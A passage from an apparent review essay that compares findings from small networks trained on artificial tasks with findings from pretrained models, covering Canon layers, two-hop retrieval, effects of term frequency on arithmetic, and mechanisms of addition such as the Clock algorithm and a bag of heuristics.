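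A fairer comparison would also give the small networks a scratchpad and fine-tune the pretrained models on as many examples as the small networks received. If the fine-tuned models then solved majority and the lookup task, the earlier failures would mostly reflect the prompt and the lack of task-specific training.

### Rankings of network designs at larger scale

Some researchers use controlled tasks to compare network designs rather than to find out which rules a model has learned. Allen-Zhu (2025), in Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, argues that ordinary benchmarks are too noisy for such comparisons at the scale most researchers can afford. For models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, changing only the initial weights or the order of the data moved benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points, which is often at least as large as the difference between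 designs.

Allen-Zhu trained networks from scratch on five artificial tasks. In one, the network follows up to 16 links in a chain without writing down the steps. In another, it lists every point on which a given point in a graph depends. The others test how many facts about invented people a network can store, whether it can evaluate nested arithmetic expressions modulo 23, and whether it can learn a language with a hierarchical structure. Allen-Zhu left out length generalization because its results vary too much with the random seed, and long addition because a language model can use a calculator for it.

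These tasks led to the Canon layer, which mixes each token's internal representation with those of the three tokens before it. On the artificial tasks, Canon layers increased the reasoning depth of transformers by 200% to 400%. Linear models, which replace attention with a fixed-size memory, stored about 40% more knowledge than transformers but followed chains only a quarter to half as long.

In Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) then tested such findings by pretraining 64 models on 1 to 2 trillion tokens of filtered web text. The models had 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, and each run at the largest size cost roughly $100,000. GLA, GDN and Mamba2 in the table are linear model designs.

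| Finding on artificial tasks, with under 100 million parameters | Pretraining with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens | Pretraining with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters and 1 to 2 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Canon layers improve transformers | No clear gain | Gain in every matched comparison |
| Canon layers help GLA most, then GDN, then Mamba2 | Not visible | Same order at every size |
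| With Canon layers, GLA matches GDN and beats Mamba2 | Differences within the noise | Confirmed |
| Linear models are worse at finding information in their input | Gap visible but less convincing | Gap persists |
| Linear models learn to follow several links more slowly than transformers | No model could follow two links | Nearly all models still close to guessing |

The gain for transformers was small but consistent. Canon layers raised the average score on 13 standard benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.5 points, and in all four settings the worst run with them beat the best run without. At 8 billion parameters, the model with Canon layers needed about 28% fewer training tokens than the one without to reach the same score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The transformers with Canon layers also used a reduced form of position encoding, so these results reflect the combined effect of both changes.

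The gap in retrieval was much larger. Allen-Zhu gave the models five people's birth years, with 500 tokens of unrelated text mixed in, and asked for one of the years. Transformers answered at least 99.5% of the questions correctly, while the linear models answered between 72% and 98% correctly. The 13 standard benchmarks did not reveal this weakness, since the linear models matched or beat the ordinary transformers on them in almost every case.

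These results are good evidence that artificial tasks can predict which of two designs will do better after ordinary pretraining. They come from the researcher who invented both the tasks and the Canon layers, and each run used the same seed with two or three learning rates, so independent replication would help. The gains at scale appeared mostly on tests of knowledge and common sense, while on the artificial tasks the main advantage for transformers was in following longer chains. No model in the large runs learned to follow even two links reliably, so those runs couldn't test whether that advantage carries over. The ranking of the designs can still be right, but the reason for it remains untested, and it doesn't show which rules the models have learned.

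### Two-hop questions in pretrained models

The last row of the table comes from a two-hop test. The input states the birth years of three people, then says that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three. The model must give the birth year of one person from the second group. Guessing among the three stated years gives 33.3% accuracy.

Allen-Zhu tested 24 combinations of model design and size on this question. When the input contained no unrelated text and was only about 100 tokens long, all but two of the models scored within five points of 33.3%, the score expected from guessing. The two transformers with 8 billion parameters scored about 50%, but they lost most of that advantage when 500 tokens of unrelated text were added. A model would score 50% if it followed the link in a quarter of the questions and guessed in the rest.

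All 24 models answered at least 99% of the one-hop questions correctly when there was no unrelated text, so they could read a birth year from the input. Changing the wording or answer format did not help on the two-hop questions, and neither did using facts about cities or colleges. The models had no post-training, and the prompt had no solved examples. A chat model, or one that can write out the intermediate name, may do much better.

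This failure needs a different explanation from the one Wang and colleagues gave for their networks trained from scratch. Those networks had to retrieve both facts from their weights, and their upper layers had no copy of the second fact. Here all the facts are in the input, where attention can reach them from any layer.

Allen-Zhu's small networks show that the architecture isn't the obstacle. A transformer with Canon layers and under 100 million parameters quickly became nearly perfect at following several links when its training data was full of such chains. Even a trillion tokens of web text apparently contain too few examples that require this, so Allen-Zhu recommends adding them to the pretraining data from early on. All 64 runs used the same corpus, so they do not test this advice. Two runs would test it if they differed only in whether a small share of the text consisted of two-hop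 questions. The test questions should use different relations from the added examples, because otherwise the model might learn only the format.

### How often the numbers occur in the corpus

Controlled experiments show that the frequency of training examples can determine what a network learns. Researchers usually can't change these frequencies for a pretrained model, but they can count them if the training corpus is public.

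Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, studied GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and two smaller models, all trained on the Pile, a public corpus of about 800 gigabytes. They counted how often each number occurs in the corpus and how often pairs of numbers occur within five words of each other. They then asked the models to add, multiply and convert units of time, and subtracted the accuracy on the rarest tenth of the numbers from the accuracy on the most common tenth.

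GPT-J averaged 35.9% accuracy on multiplication with two solved examples in the prompt. The accuracy gap between problems with common and rare first operands was 77.6 percentage points. Ranking problems instead by how often the first operand occurs near the answer increased the gap to 89.9 points. For addition, average accuracy was 88.2% and the corresponding gaps were 16.8 and 21.9 points. Accuracy was more than 20 points higher on products with 24 than on products with 23.

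The researchers used only numbers among the 200 most frequent, so even the rarest occur on the order of millions of times. The gaps therefore show that the models did unequally well on numbers they had all seen often, but they don't measure performance on numbers the models had never seen.

Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim. One likely confounder is that small and round numbers such as 2, 10 and 50 are both common in text and easy to multiply by. A network that had seen every number equally often might still do better on them.

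One could test this by training a new network on uniformly sampled products, stopping when its average accuracy is close to GPT-J's, and then calculating the gap with the frequencies from the Pile. If the gap were about as large as GPT-J's, frequency would not be needed to explain GPT-J's gap. If it were much smaller, the case for frequency would be stronger. Charton and Kempe repeated randomly chosen examples and showed that frequency can affect learning even when the frequent examples are no easier, but their result doesn't show how much of GPT-J's gap frequency explains.

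A small gap is not evidence of a rule either, because any model that gets almost everything right has almost no gap, whether it calculates the answers or has stored them. For example, the gap vanished when GPT-J converted decades to years, which only requires adding a zero to the number, and reached 99.6% accuracy with eight solved examples. The measure is useful only for tasks that a model gets partly wrong.

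Chan and colleagues' study of country sizes offers stronger evidence than a correlation with word counts alone. Both their small models and large pretrained ones tended to choose the more frequent name, and the researchers could trace this tendency through training in the small models. This still does not prove why the large models do this.

### How pretrained models add

Researchers can also look inside pretrained models for the circuits they found in small ones. Two studies of addition seem to reach conflicting conclusions.

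*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) concludes that three mid-sized language models use the Clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had found in a one-layer network trained on modular addition. The models represent each number as a point on a generalized helix, which combines a straight line with several circles. Adding one to a number moves its point a little along the line and turns it by a fixed angle on each circle.

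For example, take 47+48 and two circles, one that repeats every 10 numbers and one that repeats every 100. On the first circle, 47 is at 252° and 48 is at 288°. These angles add up to 540°, which is the same as 180°, the position of all numbers that end in 5. On the second circle, the angles are 169.2° and 172.8°, which add up to 342°, the position of 95. Adjacent answers are 36° apart on the first circle and only 3.6° apart on the second, so the first circle gives the last digit more reliably. 95 and 195 have the same position on both circles and differ only in their position on the line.

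A model could also add by moving along the line, without using circles. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* suggests that models use the Clock instead because it is more accurate. In preliminary tests, GPT-J's representation of numbers along the line was so noisy that adding this way would make the model considerably less accurate.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, also examined GPT-J, along with Pythia-6.9B and two versions of Llama 3. They concluded that the models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a collection of simple patterns that each make some answers more likely, rather than with a general algorithm or memorized answers.

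Swapping in activations from other problems showed that a few attention heads copy information about the operands and the operation to the last position. In Llama 3 8B, the paper's main focus, the MLP layers from about the middle of the network onwards then produce the answer. Only about 200 neurons in each of these layers, or 1.5%, were needed.

Many of these neurons respond to a pattern that people can recognize. For 226−68, one neuron is active because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of all answers in that range. A neuron that responded whenever both operands were even could favour even answers, which would leave 16 of the 31 candidates in the range. Enough overlapping patterns can single out 158. The researchers matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such pattern. About 500,000 sums have operands and answers of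 at most 1,000, so the neurons can't cover them all by storing one sum each.

The researchers report that the circuit accounts for 96% of the model's performance. This figure compares the score that the circuit gives the right answer with its highest score for any answer, corrected for a baseline, so it is not the percentage of problems that the circuit solves. If the right answer scored 24 and a wrong one 25, the ratio before the correction would be 0.96 even though the circuit answered wrongly. The researchers also chose only problems that the model had solved, so the analysis explains the model's correct answers better than its mistakes.

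The two accounts may partly describe the same thing. A neuron that responds to all sums ending in 5 looks like a heuristic, but a neuron detecting one position on a circle that repeats every ten numbers would respond the same way. The accounts may differ mainly in their level of detail, as in the dispute over the Clock and the Pizza, and two sufficient explanations need not contradict each other, as in Méloux and colleagues' XOR network. Neurons that respond to a range, such as 150 to 180, fit the Clock less neatly, although the straight part of the helix could supply that information.

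Small networks could help to settle this. An experimenter could train one from scratch on modular addition, confirm that it uses the Clock, and then apply Nikankin and colleagues' method to its neurons. If the method labelled most of the neurons as separate heuristics, finding a bag of heuristics in a language model would not be evidence against the Clock. If it labelled few that way, the two accounts would describe different mechanisms.

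Neither account establishes that the models learned the rule of addition. Llama 3 8B has a single token for each number up to 1,000, and the analysis by Nikankin and colleagues covers only problems whose operands and answers are each one token. To add longer numbers, a model has to combine several tokens and pass carries between them. The circuit for short numbers could be part of that procedure, but finding it does not show that the model has the rest.
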